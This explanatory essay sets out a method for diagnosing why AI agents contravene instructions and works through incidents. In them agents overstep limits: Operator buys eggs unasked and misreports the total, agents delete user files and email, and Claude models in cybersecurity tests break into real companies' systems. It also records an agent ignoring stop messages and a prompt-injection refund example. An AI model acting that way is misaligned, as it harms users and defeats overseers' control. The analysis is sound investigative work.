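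On ToolTalk, the agents mainly left out actions that the task needed, and the rate of wrong actions hardly changed. On WorkBench, the formal wording raised the share of tasks in which the agent used no tool from 0.4% to 12.2%, an increase about as large as the whole drop in success. In those tasks, the agent may have taken the request as something to answer in words. With the indirect wording, the WorkBench agent nearly always acted, but it made the wrong tool calls more often.

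The rewrites kept the information that settled the task, so a correct reading was available each time and these failures are not badly filled gaps. Some of them may not be misreadings either, since an agent can understand a request and still carry it out poorly. But the agent reached the right outcome more often when the same request was worded more plainly. *ElderBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern among phone agents, which succeeded less often with instructions such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it."

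A rule meant to prevent one of these errors can make the other more likely. If Dana tells her agent never to act on anything phrased as a question, it will leave her slides alone, but it may also ignore "Could you back up the exports?" A safer rule is to answer first and offer to act whenever it is unclear whether a message is a question or a request.

### Pagination and infinite scroll

In another session that Tang and colleagues quote, a developer working on a web page of popular memes asked "could we paginate?" The agent treated this as a request, and the developer didn't object. But the agent built infinite scroll, in which more items load as the user moves down the page. The developer then asked "how do i navigate to the next page!?" The agent replied that there was no need to, because the page already had "infinite scroll pagination".

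Tang and colleagues classify this as misread intent and attribute it to an underspecified instruction. Their definition covers cases where a request left room for interpretation and the agent filled it incorrectly, so it includes both misreadings and badly filled gaps. Whether this case is a misreading or a badly filled gap depends on what "paginate" would mean to a competent web developer.

In a website's interface, "pagination" ordinarily means dividing a list into pages that the reader can move between, and designers usually treat infinite scroll as the alternative. On that basis, the request had a correct reading, and the agent missed it by mistaking what the word refers to.

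The agent's reading is defensible because programmers also use "pagination" to mean that a server sends a long list in batches. Infinite scroll depends on such batches, and the agent's plan included changing the server to send them. But a person asking about a visible page probably didn't mean pagination in this sense, so this is still a misreading, though a much closer case than the README.

If the developer had instead written "the page loads too many memes at once", numbered pages and infinite scroll would both have been reasonable solutions, and an agent that picked the one the developer liked less would have filled a gap badly rather than misread the instruction. The actual request to paginate still left some gaps, such as how many memes to put on each page.

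### Scope, exceptions and conditions

Scope errors often involve small words such as "only", "before", "all" and "not". Suppose Dana asks the agent to delete "old exports and logs". She may mean all the logs or just the old ones. If the folder holds a log that the agent is still writing to, a competent reader would choose the narrower meaning.

Negation can be a particular problem. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) gave language models moral statements in various grammatical forms, including negative ones such as "They should NOT rob the store". The open-source models disagreed with these negative statements 80% of the time, as if the "not" were missing. The models were making ethical judgments, with no tools or task, so the result does not show that an agent told not to delete a file would delete it. It still gives Dana a reason to prefer "Keep march.csv" to a sentence with two negatives.

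An agent given a conditional instruction has to work out whether the condition holds before it knows what to do. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording on one standing rule, which was to add a short marker comment to every Python function the agent created or changed. They wrote the rule as a direct order, an order with a reason, a condition beginning "If you add or modify", and a prohibition beginning "Never add or modify", with "without the comment" later in the sentence. All four versions required the same behavior and appeared in the same place in the instruction file.

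Claude Opus 5 complied fully in 78.0% of sessions with the direct order and 64.2% with the condition. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 71.6% with the direct order, 35.6% with the condition and 17.3% with the prohibition. The researchers tried only one sentence in each style, so some of the difference may come from those particular sentences.

The agents may not have misread anything. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that agents overlook a conditional rule more easily because they must first notice that their own action triggers it. Overlooking a rule in the prompt is a weak violation. An agent misreads the rule only if it takes the sentence to mean something else, for example that only new functions need the marker. Logs showing that an agent marked every new function but no modified ones could be evidence of misreading, but a missing marker alone could result from either error.

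### The Operator egg purchase

In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to look for cheap eggs, and it bought some. Operator was a preview agent that worked through its own web browser. According to his column, which the NZ Herald republished, Fowler asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. He also logged in to his grocery delivery accounts so that it could search them, but didn't think about the credit cards saved there.

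Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a minimum order of $20. Fowler told Operator it could add more eggs to check the final price. It switched to another service, Instacart, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, he got an alert on his phone that he had made a purchase.

The eggs cost $13.19. Operator also paid $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees, a $3 tip, a $3 priority fee and 25 cents for a bag, for a total of $31.43. It reported the total to Fowler as $19.68.

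The obvious explanation is that Operator misread "find". A competent reader would take the request as one for information: which eggs, from where, at what price. "Find" sometimes includes getting the thing, as when someone in a hurry says "find me a taxi". An agent needs the address, the logins and the mention of delivery just to look up delivery prices, so these don't show that Fowler wanted it to buy the eggs. The best evidence that he did is his remark about adding eggs, which allowed Operator to put goods in a basket. But he said this was to check the price, which a shopper can do without placing the order. If Operator took the request to include buying, it misread the scope.

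Operator may have followed the word "cheapest" better than it seems. Fowler points out that the Instacart eggs cost more than twice as much as the others, but reaching Mercato's minimum with eggs alone would have taken four dozen, or $23.96 before any fees. It was not entirely clear whether "cheapest" meant the lowest price per dozen or the smallest total bill, and Operator could have reported both. The tip and the priority fee are harder to defend on either reading.

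The task of finding the eggs was complete once Operator had a price to report, so buying them did not fill a gap. Fowler never said "don't buy them", but that did not give Operator permission to, just as a neighbor who has a key for watering the plants does not have permission to do everything the owner hasn't forbidden.

People tend to withhold this permission even when they want the product. In *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan had fifteen people play shoppers and choose how much a purchasing agent could do without asking. In the most favorable cases, where the product suited the shopper, the price was normal and the shopper could return it, 37 of 63 answers still did not allow an automatic purchase. In 33 of those 37, the participant wanted the agent to ask first. Fowler had given his agent much less reason to buy than the agent had in these cases.

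Operator may also have read the request correctly but failed to recognize that it was placing an order. If it clicked the last checkout button to see the final price, it made the purchase because it misinterpreted what the button did. Fowler noticed that Operator repeatedly misinterpreted what was in its browser. For example, while looking for a cheaper internet plan, it missed a minus sign and mistook a $13 saving for a price of $13 a month. A misreading is the more likely explanation, but it isn't certain because nobody has published Operator's reasoning during the purchase.

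The purchase also broke an OpenAI rule. Fowler reports that Operator was supposed to get the user's confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase. The rule would have applied even if he had told Operator to buy the eggs, so misreading "find" cannot excuse the missing confirmation. OpenAI told him that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

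The purchase therefore broke the developer's rule, but it was not necessarily an instruction violation. It is not known whether the rule was in the model's prompt, whether OpenAI had tried to train the model to ask, or whether a separate part of the harness was responsible for the check. OpenAI said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which is consistent with either the model failing to ask or the harness failing to pass the question on. It also promised better detection of "ambiguous scenarios where the model should default to asking for user input". That might help with ambiguous requests, but Fowler's was fairly clear. An agent that confidently misreads a request won't detect any ambiguity, so a confirmation step protects the user only if it applies to every purchase.

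## False beliefs and malfunctions

In Dana's fourth run, the agent understood that it had to keep one complete copy of each export, but it deleted the only complete copy of march.csv because it wrongly believed the subfolder held another.

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, used a shopping trip to separate errors of action from errors of belief. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the man had butter on his list and bought margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective wrote down butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's notes. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, says that the detective fixes a mismatch by changing his list and the shopper by changing the contents of the basket. Philosophers now call this a difference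 in direction of fit.

An AI agent does the jobs of both the shopper and the detective. Dana's instruction is its shopping list, and its picture of her folder is its detective's record, which it needs in order to follow the list. A shopper who mistakes margarine for butter makes a mistake in what he does, because he puts the wrong thing in his basket. But the cause is a mistake of the detective's kind, a false belief about what the item is, so he will say he bought butter if asked.

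An investigator can use this to tell a false belief from a violation by comparing what the instruction required, what the agent recorded and what happened. After the fourth run, the agent might report that it had removed a spare and left one complete copy. That report matches Dana's instruction but not what is on her disk, which suggests a false belief. After the second run, it might report that it had deleted march.csv to save space. That report is accurate, so the agent knew what it was deleting, and because the deletion went against the instruction, the cause must be a violation or a misreading. The comparison depends on a reliable record, but an agent could write a reassuring report to cover a breach, and a report written long after the act may be a reconstruction.

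### The Gemini CLI deletion

In a well-known case from July 2025, Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to tidy up some folders. Gupta was a product lead at a cybersecurity firm. According to a Mashable report quoted on Slashdot, he called himself a "curious product manager" experimenting with building software through AI. He was trying out Gemini CLI in a folder of earlier experiments with Claude. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the loss to July 21.

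Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the files to a folder called "anuraag_xyz project". This is his account of what happened next.

1. The agent could not rename the folder, because it was working inside it. It recognized this and proposed creating the new folder and moving the files there.
2. It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder, with a destination next to the current one. The command failed, so the new folder never existed.
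3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, in which the asterisk stands for all the files in the current folder.
4. It noticed that the subfolders were still in place and began moving them one by one.
5. Gupta looked on his desktop for the new folder and could not find it. He asked the agent to undo the changes, and it searched for the files without success.

The agent then wrote that it had failed him "completely and catastrophically".

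WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) repeats Gupta's explanation of the third step. When the destination folder doesn't exist, the Windows `move` command treats the folder's name as a new name for the file. Each file therefore took the same name and overwrote the one before it, so only the last file was left.

That explanation may be wrong. Programmers disputed it in a Hacker News discussion that the site frontpage reproduces. One pointed out that `move` refuses to combine several files into one and stops with an error. Another noted that overwriting would have left a file with the missing folder's name, but the agent's output showed none. A third suspected that the move had worked and the agent had searched in the wrong place, though Gupta had also looked for the folder himself. Gupta had warned readers that he knew almost nothing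 about the Windows command line and had written the analysis with AI's help.

The dispute is about how the files disappeared. In Gupta's account, the agent read its instructions correctly, and its commands would have done what he asked if the folder had existed.

### The tool, the inference and the check

A command that fails and returns an error is working properly, so a failed `mkdir` is not necessarily a malfunction. It would be a malfunction if the harness reported the failure to the model as a success, or did not report it at all. The agent wrote afterward that the command had "likely failed silently", but this was a guess. One programmer on frontpage wondered whether the harness had blocked the command because the destination lay outside the folders that Gemini CLI was allowed to change. If so, and if the harness returned a clear rejection, the model overlooked a rejection that was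 in its prompt.

Tools sometimes report success wrongly. *CLI*, a bug report on the forum of the note-taking program Obsidian, describes a command that moves a note into a newly created folder. The command prints "Moved:" and returns the code for success, but the note disappears from the program's file list and search until the user reloads the program. No AI agent was involved, but one could easily go wrong. It would believe that the note was available in its new folder if it trusted the message, and it might conclude that the note was lost and create a second one if it checked with Obsidian's search. It would have to check the disk outside Obsidian to get the right answer.

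The model's inference should be judged separately from the tool's output. On most command lines, no output means success, so an agent that gets no error from `mkdir` has a fairly good reason to think the folder exists. If `mkdir` returned an error, the same conclusion would be careless. Gupta believed that the agent had misinterpreted a failed command, an explanation that reflects worse on the agent.

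The agent should have checked its inference, even if it was reasonable, before moving every file Gupta had in the folder. WinBuzzer reports his complaint that the agent never did a "read-after-write" check, meaning it never looked to see whether its command had worked. Listing the parent folder would have taken one more command. Gupta had not told the agent whether to verify its steps, so it filled a gap in his instructions with a poor choice about how to do the task. The missing check did not cause the false belief, but it left the belief uncorrected until the files were gone.

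The same omission appears in *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a report on the forum of the code editor Cursor. An agent wrote a renaming script for one command-line language, bash, but the script ran in another, zsh, and the files overwrote one another. The user stresses that the request was clear and that the agent never compared the number of files before and after. The agent was probably wrong about which command-line language the machine used, and nothing in the user's files would have corrected that belief.

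An agent can also issue a wrong command when all its beliefs about the files are correct. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity quotes the agent as saying it wiped a hard drive because a syntax error in its delete command made Windows start from the top of the drive. If that is right, the agent meant to delete the correct target but typed something else, which is closer to one of Reason's slips. An accurate list of folders would have stopped Gupta's agent by showing that the destination was missing, but it would not have helped the Antigravity agent. However, the only evidence for the slip is the agent's own account.

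### Beliefs that users supply

Gupta's agent inferred that the new folder existed; Gupta never told it so. Other false beliefs come from the agent's principals, the people it acts for.

Suppose that in the fourth run Dana had added, "The copies in the backup folder are complete, I checked." She is wrong, and the agent, relying on this, deletes march.csv. Calling the agent careless would be odd, because people who delegate expect the agent to take their word about their own files. An agent that rechecked everything would be nearly as tiresome as one that asked about everything.

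But the agent shouldn't rely on her word when it has evidence that she is mistaken. If it lists the backup folder and sees that the copy of march.csv is half the size of the original, it should stop and tell her, because she probably doesn't know.

| Why the agent believes the backup is complete | Evidence against it in the prompt | What explains the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| It compared the file names | None, because it never looked | A belief it formed carelessly |
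| Dana told it so | None | A false belief that Dana supplied |
| Dana told it so | The copy is half the size of the original | A belief from Dana that the agent should have questioned |
| A tool wrongly reported the two files as identical | None | A malfunction |

An agent should need less evidence to doubt its principal when the consequences of the principal being wrong are worse. A small difference in size between the original file and its copy would hardly matter if the agent were moving the original to the trash, but it is reason enough to open the file before deleting it permanently.

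In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents notice this kind of evidence. They ran agents in six simulated work environments, looked for moments when an agent was likely to go wrong, and froze each run just before the decision. They could then give different models the same instruction, history and current screen, and ask for the next action. They kept only moments when this material was enough for a correct decision, so any model that failed had the facts it needed.

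In one group of these moments, the instructions are ambiguous, incomplete or misleading, and the agent can discover the problem only by looking at the environment. For example, a user might plausibly blame a bug on the wrong part of a program, and the agent could see the mistake by reading the code. In this group, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted on invented or misperceived information in 20.3% of cases, GPT-4o in 34.8% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 48.6%. Some of the instructions are misleading and others merely leave something out, so these figures don't measure only misplaced trust in the user.

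Most of the models did worst when the user asked for something the environment made impossible, such as filling in a field that a form does not have. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed in 45.7% of these cases and GPT-4o in 59.3%. In a similar example from Anscombe, if she went shopping in Oxford with "tackle for catching sharks" on her list and came home without it, nobody would think she had shopped badly, because the mistake was in the list. An agent given an impossible request should likewise report that it can't be done, but these models often substituted something else and carried on as if it were what the user had asked for.

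Another case closely resembles Gupta's. An agent had to send several employees messages about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open the chat with Mark Johnson, but its click was malformed and the screen still showed Mike's chat. The agent assumed it had switched and sent Mike the message about Mark's password. When the environment had not changed as expected, failure rates ranged from 20.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 56.4% for two Llama models.

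These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The scoring was also rough, since the model that judged the answers agreed with human annotators in only 76% of a sample of 160. The method is still useful because it keeps the contents of the prompt fixed. Zhang and colleagues count an action as hallucinated only if it rests on fabricated or misperceived information, so an agent that believed Dana about the backup, with nothing to contradict her, would have acted on a false belief without hallucinating.

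In tests where a language model plays the user, agents can be blamed for false beliefs that the simulated user supplied. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, audited 872 conversations from one such benchmark. In 244 of them (28%), the simulated user made an error serious enough to affect the task, so an agent that failed in one of those conversations may have done nothing wrong.

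### Models told they had no internet access

In a series of cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations after being wrongly told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had left the connection open. In each test, the model had to find a piece of secret information on the systems of a fictional company.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three intrusions, which Anthropic then considered closer to operational failures because the models had apparently believed that their targets were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth intrusion and withdrew that explanation. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models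 believed based on what they had written. It attributed the intrusions to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way favors continuing, and to recklessness, a willingness to pursue the task even when this could cause harm.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Outside machines installed the software, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a company's database. Throughout the run, the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

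Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the output of each tool call from that run, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly labeled its evidence as real in about 1% of cases. The difference is large but not conclusive, because the model had read a prompt that described a simulation and the copies had not. That prompt gave the model good reason to be slower to accept realistic outputs as real.

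Other results are harder to explain as trust in the prompt. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model settled on its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of answers. By its 250th action, the share had dropped to about 15%, even though evidence that the systems were real had accumulated. The model was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm (27% of answers versus 13%) when Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read.

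In the most useful experiment, Anthropic returned to the point before the model committed to going ahead and added signs that the system was real. The model then wrote that the system might be real in 88% of continuations, up from about 11%. It went ahead in about 45% of continuations with or without the added signs.

Mythos 5's attack passes the earlier test of whether the act would have complied if the belief had been true, since attacking a simulated system hurts nobody. But a belief can justify an act without having much to do with why the agent performed it. For a false belief to explain an act, the agent must also behave differently when the belief changes. Mythos 5 behaved almost the same when it moderately doubted that the system was simulated.

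When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the system was live on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So the false belief that the system was simulated mattered to some extent, but the model went ahead whenever it had any room to doubt that the system was real.

The people who ran the tests are responsible for giving the model a false belief, but the model contributed to the failure by holding on to that belief through hours of contrary evidence. Similarly, a demolition worker may start work if his foreman tells him that a building is empty. If he then hears voices inside and keeps going, the foreman's word no longer excuses him, even if he repeats it truthfully.

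Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the company had the same name as the fictional target. It almost never tested this assumption. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, so a false belief about authorization explains much of its behavior. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a full replica. It stopped as soon as it realized its mistake, but that may have been luck, since it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the later part of the record.

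None of the prompts listed which systems were within the exercise, but the instruction covered a fictional company, and a competent reader would have limited the attack to that company. The omission did not permit attacks on anyone else, just as Dana's agent was not allowed to use a colleague's password because she hadn't mentioned passwords.

Anthropic was assessing its own models, though it also signed an agreement with the evaluator METR for an independent investigation. Its revised explanation is less favorable to the models than the first, which makes it somewhat more credible. In a simulated replica of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that their environment was simulated. Because they were right, the test can't show what they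 would do if they wrongly believed a real environment was simulated.

### What compaction does to a run

In the Mythos 5 record, the model's answers about real-world harm also changed abruptly twice for reasons unrelated to new evidence. Both changes came just after the harness compacted the history into a summary. The model almost stopped acknowledging possible harm after the first compaction, and its rate of acknowledgment jumped to about 40% after the second. A different emphasis in the summary can change what the model writes next.

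Compaction can affect instructions as well as beliefs, as it did in Dana's fifth run. The instruction "Keep march.csv" was easy to leave out of the summary because it was one short line near the beginning, about a file the agent had not reached yet.

Losing that line was a malfunction. Compaction itself is a normal operation that usually does no harm, and without it a long task would stop when the context window was full.

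### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known loss of this kind happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, who was using an OpenClaw agent to sort her email. The agent had worked well for weeks on what she called a toy inbox. She then told it to check her real inbox too and suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". According to her explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and her original instruction was lost.

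The agent began clearing out the inbox. In the screenshot that Willison describes, one of its commands includes a comment about a "Nuclear option", which was to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on its keep list. Another comment reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue sent the agent four messages from her phone in about three minutes, but it kept issuing commands. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed its processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them.

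Yue's diagnosis is plausible. The same workflow had been reliable on a small inbox, where the history presumably never grew long enough to need a summary, but failed on a large one. The mention of a keep list suggests that the agent's sorting work had survived in some form but the order to wait had not. However, these accounts do not include the summary, so she can't rule out that it still contained the order and the agent ignored it.

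The loss of the words "don't action" can't fully explain why the agent deleted anything. Yue had asked for suggestions, and an agent still trying to suggest what to delete would have had no reason to delete anything, even without those words. Only the summary could show whether it turned the request for suggestions into a cleanup task, or kept the request and the agent misread it.

A leftover standing rule might also have contributed. When someone asked whether she had told the agent to be proactive, Yue said she had removed every such line she could find from its configuration files but might have missed one. A "be proactive" rule left in those files could have outlasted "don't action until I tell you to", which she had given only in conversation.

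Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". The mistake was her false belief that the agent's success on the toy inbox showed how it would behave on the real one. The small test would not have revealed the problem.

### Whether an agent can violate a lost instruction

Yue had not withdrawn her order to wait when the agent began deleting, and the order clearly covered the deletions, so the agent contravened it. Whether the agent violated the order depends on whether it still had the order, and that seems to depend on what counts as "the agent".

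Suppose the word means only the model. When the model requested the first deletion, it had only what was in the prompt. If her order was lost before it reached the prompt, the model could not have followed or defied it.

If the agent is the model together with its harness, as elsewhere in this discussion, then it did receive the order. It had acknowledged such orders for weeks, and the full conversation, including her order, was still on Yue's phone. In that case the order was lost inside the agent, which looks more like forgetting.

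A magazine reader may be in a similar position if she cancels her subscription by letter, the mailroom loses the letter, and the billing department charges her again. She can rightly say that the magazine ignored her cancellation, no matter where the letter was lost. But she would be wrong to accuse either the billing clerk or the magazine as a whole of defying her, because the clerk never saw the letter and nobody at the magazine decided to keep charging her despite it.

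The wider meaning of "agent" therefore changes where the fault lies, but it doesn't make the fault an instruction violation. A person who forgets an order hasn't overridden it, even if they are to blame for forgetting. An agent violates an instruction only if it had the instruction in a form that could affect its choice, and text in a log that the model never sees can't affect that choice.

If a badly built harness lost every inconvenient rule, its agent would never violate anything, but it would still contravene instructions, and each contravention would count as a malfunction. One might object that this lets the agent off too easily, but Yue finds it more useful to trace the failure to the people who built the harness.

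The answer would be different if the order to wait had been left out of the summary deliberately. In many harnesses, a model writes the summary. If the record showed that the model had noted the order, seen that it hindered finishing the job, and omitted it for that reason, the violation would have occurred when the model wrote the summary. Nothing in Yue's account suggests this.

After the incident, the agent admitted that it had violated Yue's instruction. According to Windows Central, it also said it had saved a hard rule to its memory that it must show the plan and get explicit approval before acting. The admission is weak evidence that the instruction had been in the prompt earlier, because Yue was by then complaining about the violation. The new rule may help if the harness includes it in the prompt on every call.

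### The stop messages

Compaction can't excuse what happened after Yue began sending messages, because those messages were new instructions, written after the old one had disappeared. They have to be judged separately from the old instruction, and the verdict differs from one message to the next.

| Time | Message | If it was in the prompt when the agent issued its next command |
|---|---|---|
| 6:00 PM | A question about what was going on and what the agent was doing | The agent ignored a request for an explanation, but not yet an order to stop |
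| 6:01 PM | "Do not do that" | The agent could have taken "that" to mean only its latest command |
| 6:02 PM | "Stop don't do anything" | Violation |
| 6:03 PM | "STOP OPENCLAW" | Violation |

A sensible assistant would have stopped at the first message, because an owner who asks what on earth it is doing to her mail probably doesn't want it to continue. "Do not do that" was already an order. An agent that responded by replacing one delete command with another would have read that order far too narrowly, and the message at 6:02 cannot be read narrowly at all.

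All of this assumes that the messages reached the model. Yue's phone showed them in the conversation, but that proves only that she sent them. A harness may hold new messages until the agent finishes its current run, so the model could have kept working without seeing them. The model may also have started a command that repeated the deletions by itself. While such a command runs, the harness doesn't call the model, so a message can't take effect. Given the comment about looping, this could have happened for part of the time, but the screenshot shows the agent issuing new commands between her messages, so the harness was still calling the model.

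If the messages never got through, the cause was a second malfunction, separate from the lost order. It was arguably worse, because a user can put up with an agent that sometimes forgets as long as she can stop it.

If the orders did get through, the agent probably violated them in the weak sense, meaning that they were in its prompt but had no visible effect on what it did. Experiments on Mythos 5 show how this can happen. Anthropic inserted a reminder to leave alone any system that the task did not name. When the reminder was the last thing in the prompt, the model stopped at once in 90% of reruns. It stopped in 55% when the reminder was followed by one turn of the model's own activity, and in 40% when it was followed by three. Without the reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the model continues what it has been doing because its recent history is full of that activity.

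The comparison with Yue's agent is loose because the models and tasks were different. Momentum also doesn't easily explain why an agent would ignore a message that had only just arrived. With four messages sent in three minutes, an order to stop should have been near the end of the prompt most of the time. That makes late delivery somewhat more likely than disobedience. A log of the prompts from 6:01 onward would show which happened, but Yue's posts do not include one.

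Killing the processes worked because it depended neither on the model nor on the delivery of messages.

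## Sorting mixed cases

Within a few minutes, Summer Yue's agent may have lost one instruction, misread a request and ignored several messages telling it to stop. No single label covers all three, so mixed cases like this are easier to sort if an investigator classifies each intermediate choice separately.

### One choice at a time

Published accounts tend to give one cause for a whole incident. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, attributes an April 2026 deletion to an agent "misinterpreting a routine task". Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, traces a different deletion to a "small setup mistake on a new laptop". Both incidents, discussed below, involved several choices that went wrong for different reasons.

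Labeling whole runs also produces misleading statistics. In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 358 tasks, each with about eight explicit requirements on how to do the work. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called Cline, met 70.1% of the individual requirements but passed every check on only 19.0% of the tasks. Someone who labeled whole runs would report that it broke its instructions on 81% of the tasks, although it followed most of them.

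*Failure as a Process* (2026) assigns one decisive error to each of 1,184 failed coding-agent runs. The most common trigger, at 30.7%, was a false premise, an unverified assumption about the task or the environment. Assigning one error per run is a sensible way to decide what to fix first. But the false-premise category combines misreadings of the task with false beliefs about the environment, and a run with both would count only once.

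Investigators should often classify an earlier step than the one that does the damage. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) notes that a failure can become visible at one step when an earlier step did more to determine the outcome. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The payment only carries out the decision, so an investigator should classify the decision and not count the payment and the confirmation as two more failures.

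One command can also carry out several choices, as the permanent deletion of march.csv did. A practical rule is to split an action when different instructions, readings or beliefs concern different parts of it, and otherwise to treat it as one action.

### The order of questions

For each choice, an investigator can ask five questions in a fixed order.

| Question | Where to look | A fault here suggests |
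|---|---|---|
| What had people told the agent? | Messages, standing rules, the developer's instructions | Nothing yet, but the answer is the standard for the rest |
| What reached the model? | The prompt at the time, including summaries and tool results | Malfunction |
| How did the agent read it? | Plans and reasoning from before the act | Misreading |
| What did the agent believe about the environment? | Tool results, notes, progress reports | False belief |
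| What did the instruction leave open? | The instruction in its context, together with the true facts | Gap-filling |

If the instruction ruled the act out and the first four questions reveal no fault, the remaining explanation is an instruction violation.

The order matters because each answer depends on earlier ones. An investigator can't ask how the agent read a sentence that compaction had removed from its prompt, and can't tell whether a belief mattered without knowing what the agent was trying to do. The question about gaps comes last because an instruction can seem to leave a choice open when something else settles it. The investigator may not yet have found a standing rule that applies, or a fact about the files may leave only one sensible option.

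An agent can misread an instruction and also be wrong about the files, so an investigator who finds one fault should still go through the rest of the list and record every fault.

Other researchers have used similar procedures. *AgentRx* locates the critical step in a failed run and classifies it with a checklist of yes-or-no questions. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes eleven ways in which people and AI agents misunderstand each other, and gives coders a question to tell each from the one most like it. One of these questions is whether a party held a false belief or failed to use what it already knew. It also separates a false belief about the environment from a weak violation.

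Treating violation as whatever remains once the other causes are ruled out has a precedent: Tang and colleagues use a leftover label for instruction-following failures. But such a category also collects cases whose actual cause the investigator failed to find. When evidence on any of the first four questions is missing, the investigator can conclude only "violation or malfunction", or whichever other pair the evidence still allows.

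### The repair test

When the questions reveal more than one fault, the investigator must still decide which one explains the act. In a proposed method called the repair test, the investigator looks for the smallest change that would have led the agent to choose differently, with everything else left as it was. The test is new, and nobody has checked how well it works on a large set of cases.

| Repair | Explanation | Example from Dana's five runs |
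|---|---|---|
| Add an instruction | Gap-filling | Run 1: add "Keep march.csv" |
| Reword an instruction | Misreading | Run 3: replace "before March" with "from January and February" |
| Correct a fact | False belief | Run 4: tell the agent that the copy in the subfolder lacks half its rows |
| Mend the machinery | Malfunction | Run 5: keep "Keep march.csv" in the summary |
| None, because everything needed was in place | Instruction violation | Run 2 |

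Often more than one change would have prevented the failure. In the fourth run, the file would have survived if Dana had added "Don't delete anything from the main folder", or if the agent had known that the other copy was incomplete. But Dana had already told the agent to keep one complete copy of each export. Once the agent knows the other copy is incomplete, that instruction rules out the deletion, and the added one is unnecessary. An added instruction therefore counts as the repair only if the choice would still have been open after the investigator had corrected the agent's facts, its reading of the instructions and any malfunction.

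Repairing the machinery means getting it to do what it was supposed to do, such as delivering a message or reporting an error. Adding a barrier does not count as a repair. A harness that blocked every delete command would have saved march.csv in all five runs, so we can't tell why the agent deleted the file from the fact that a block would have worked. Similarly, the lack of a confirmation step is not a malfunction, even if adding one may well be the best remedy.

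Shah considers failures that happen only if two steps both go wrong. Fixing either step prevents the failure, so an investigator who tests them one at a time will find each fully responsible. Shah divides the responsibility with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over every combination of the other steps. In a simulated case with two such steps, the method gave them nearly equal shares of 0.44 and 0.45. An investigator who only wants to sort the failure can record both explanations without calculating shares.

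The opposite case is harder to spot. Suppose compaction removed "Keep march.csv" from the summary, but the agent would have deleted the file even if the line had been there. Restoring the line would not have saved the file, so testing one change at a time misses the malfunction. Asking the questions in order reveals it, because the second question is about what was in the prompt, whether or not the missing line would have changed the outcome.

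With good records, researchers can run such tests instead of imagining them. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) took failed runs on mathematics, programming and research questions, replaced one step at a time and reassessed the outcome. They held a step responsible if any of three proposed replacements turned the failure into a success. By this standard, they found a small repair for 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). For three of their four sets of tasks, though, they had a model predict the new outcome instead of rerunning the steps.

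One success out of three attempts is also weak evidence, since an agent may act differently on a second try even if nothing has changed. Shah deals with this by rerunning the agent many times from the same point and comparing how often the bad outcome occurs. Ji and colleagues also had many runs to compare, since they ran each job under 32 wordings. For agents, "would have prevented the act" is best understood as "would have made it much less likely".

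Most people who lose a database to an agent can't run the repair test. *DoVer* (2025) tests explanations of failures by editing an agent's messages and rerunning it, which requires detailed logs and a way to restore a run partway through. Without these, people can only imagine the repair and judge what the agent would probably have done.

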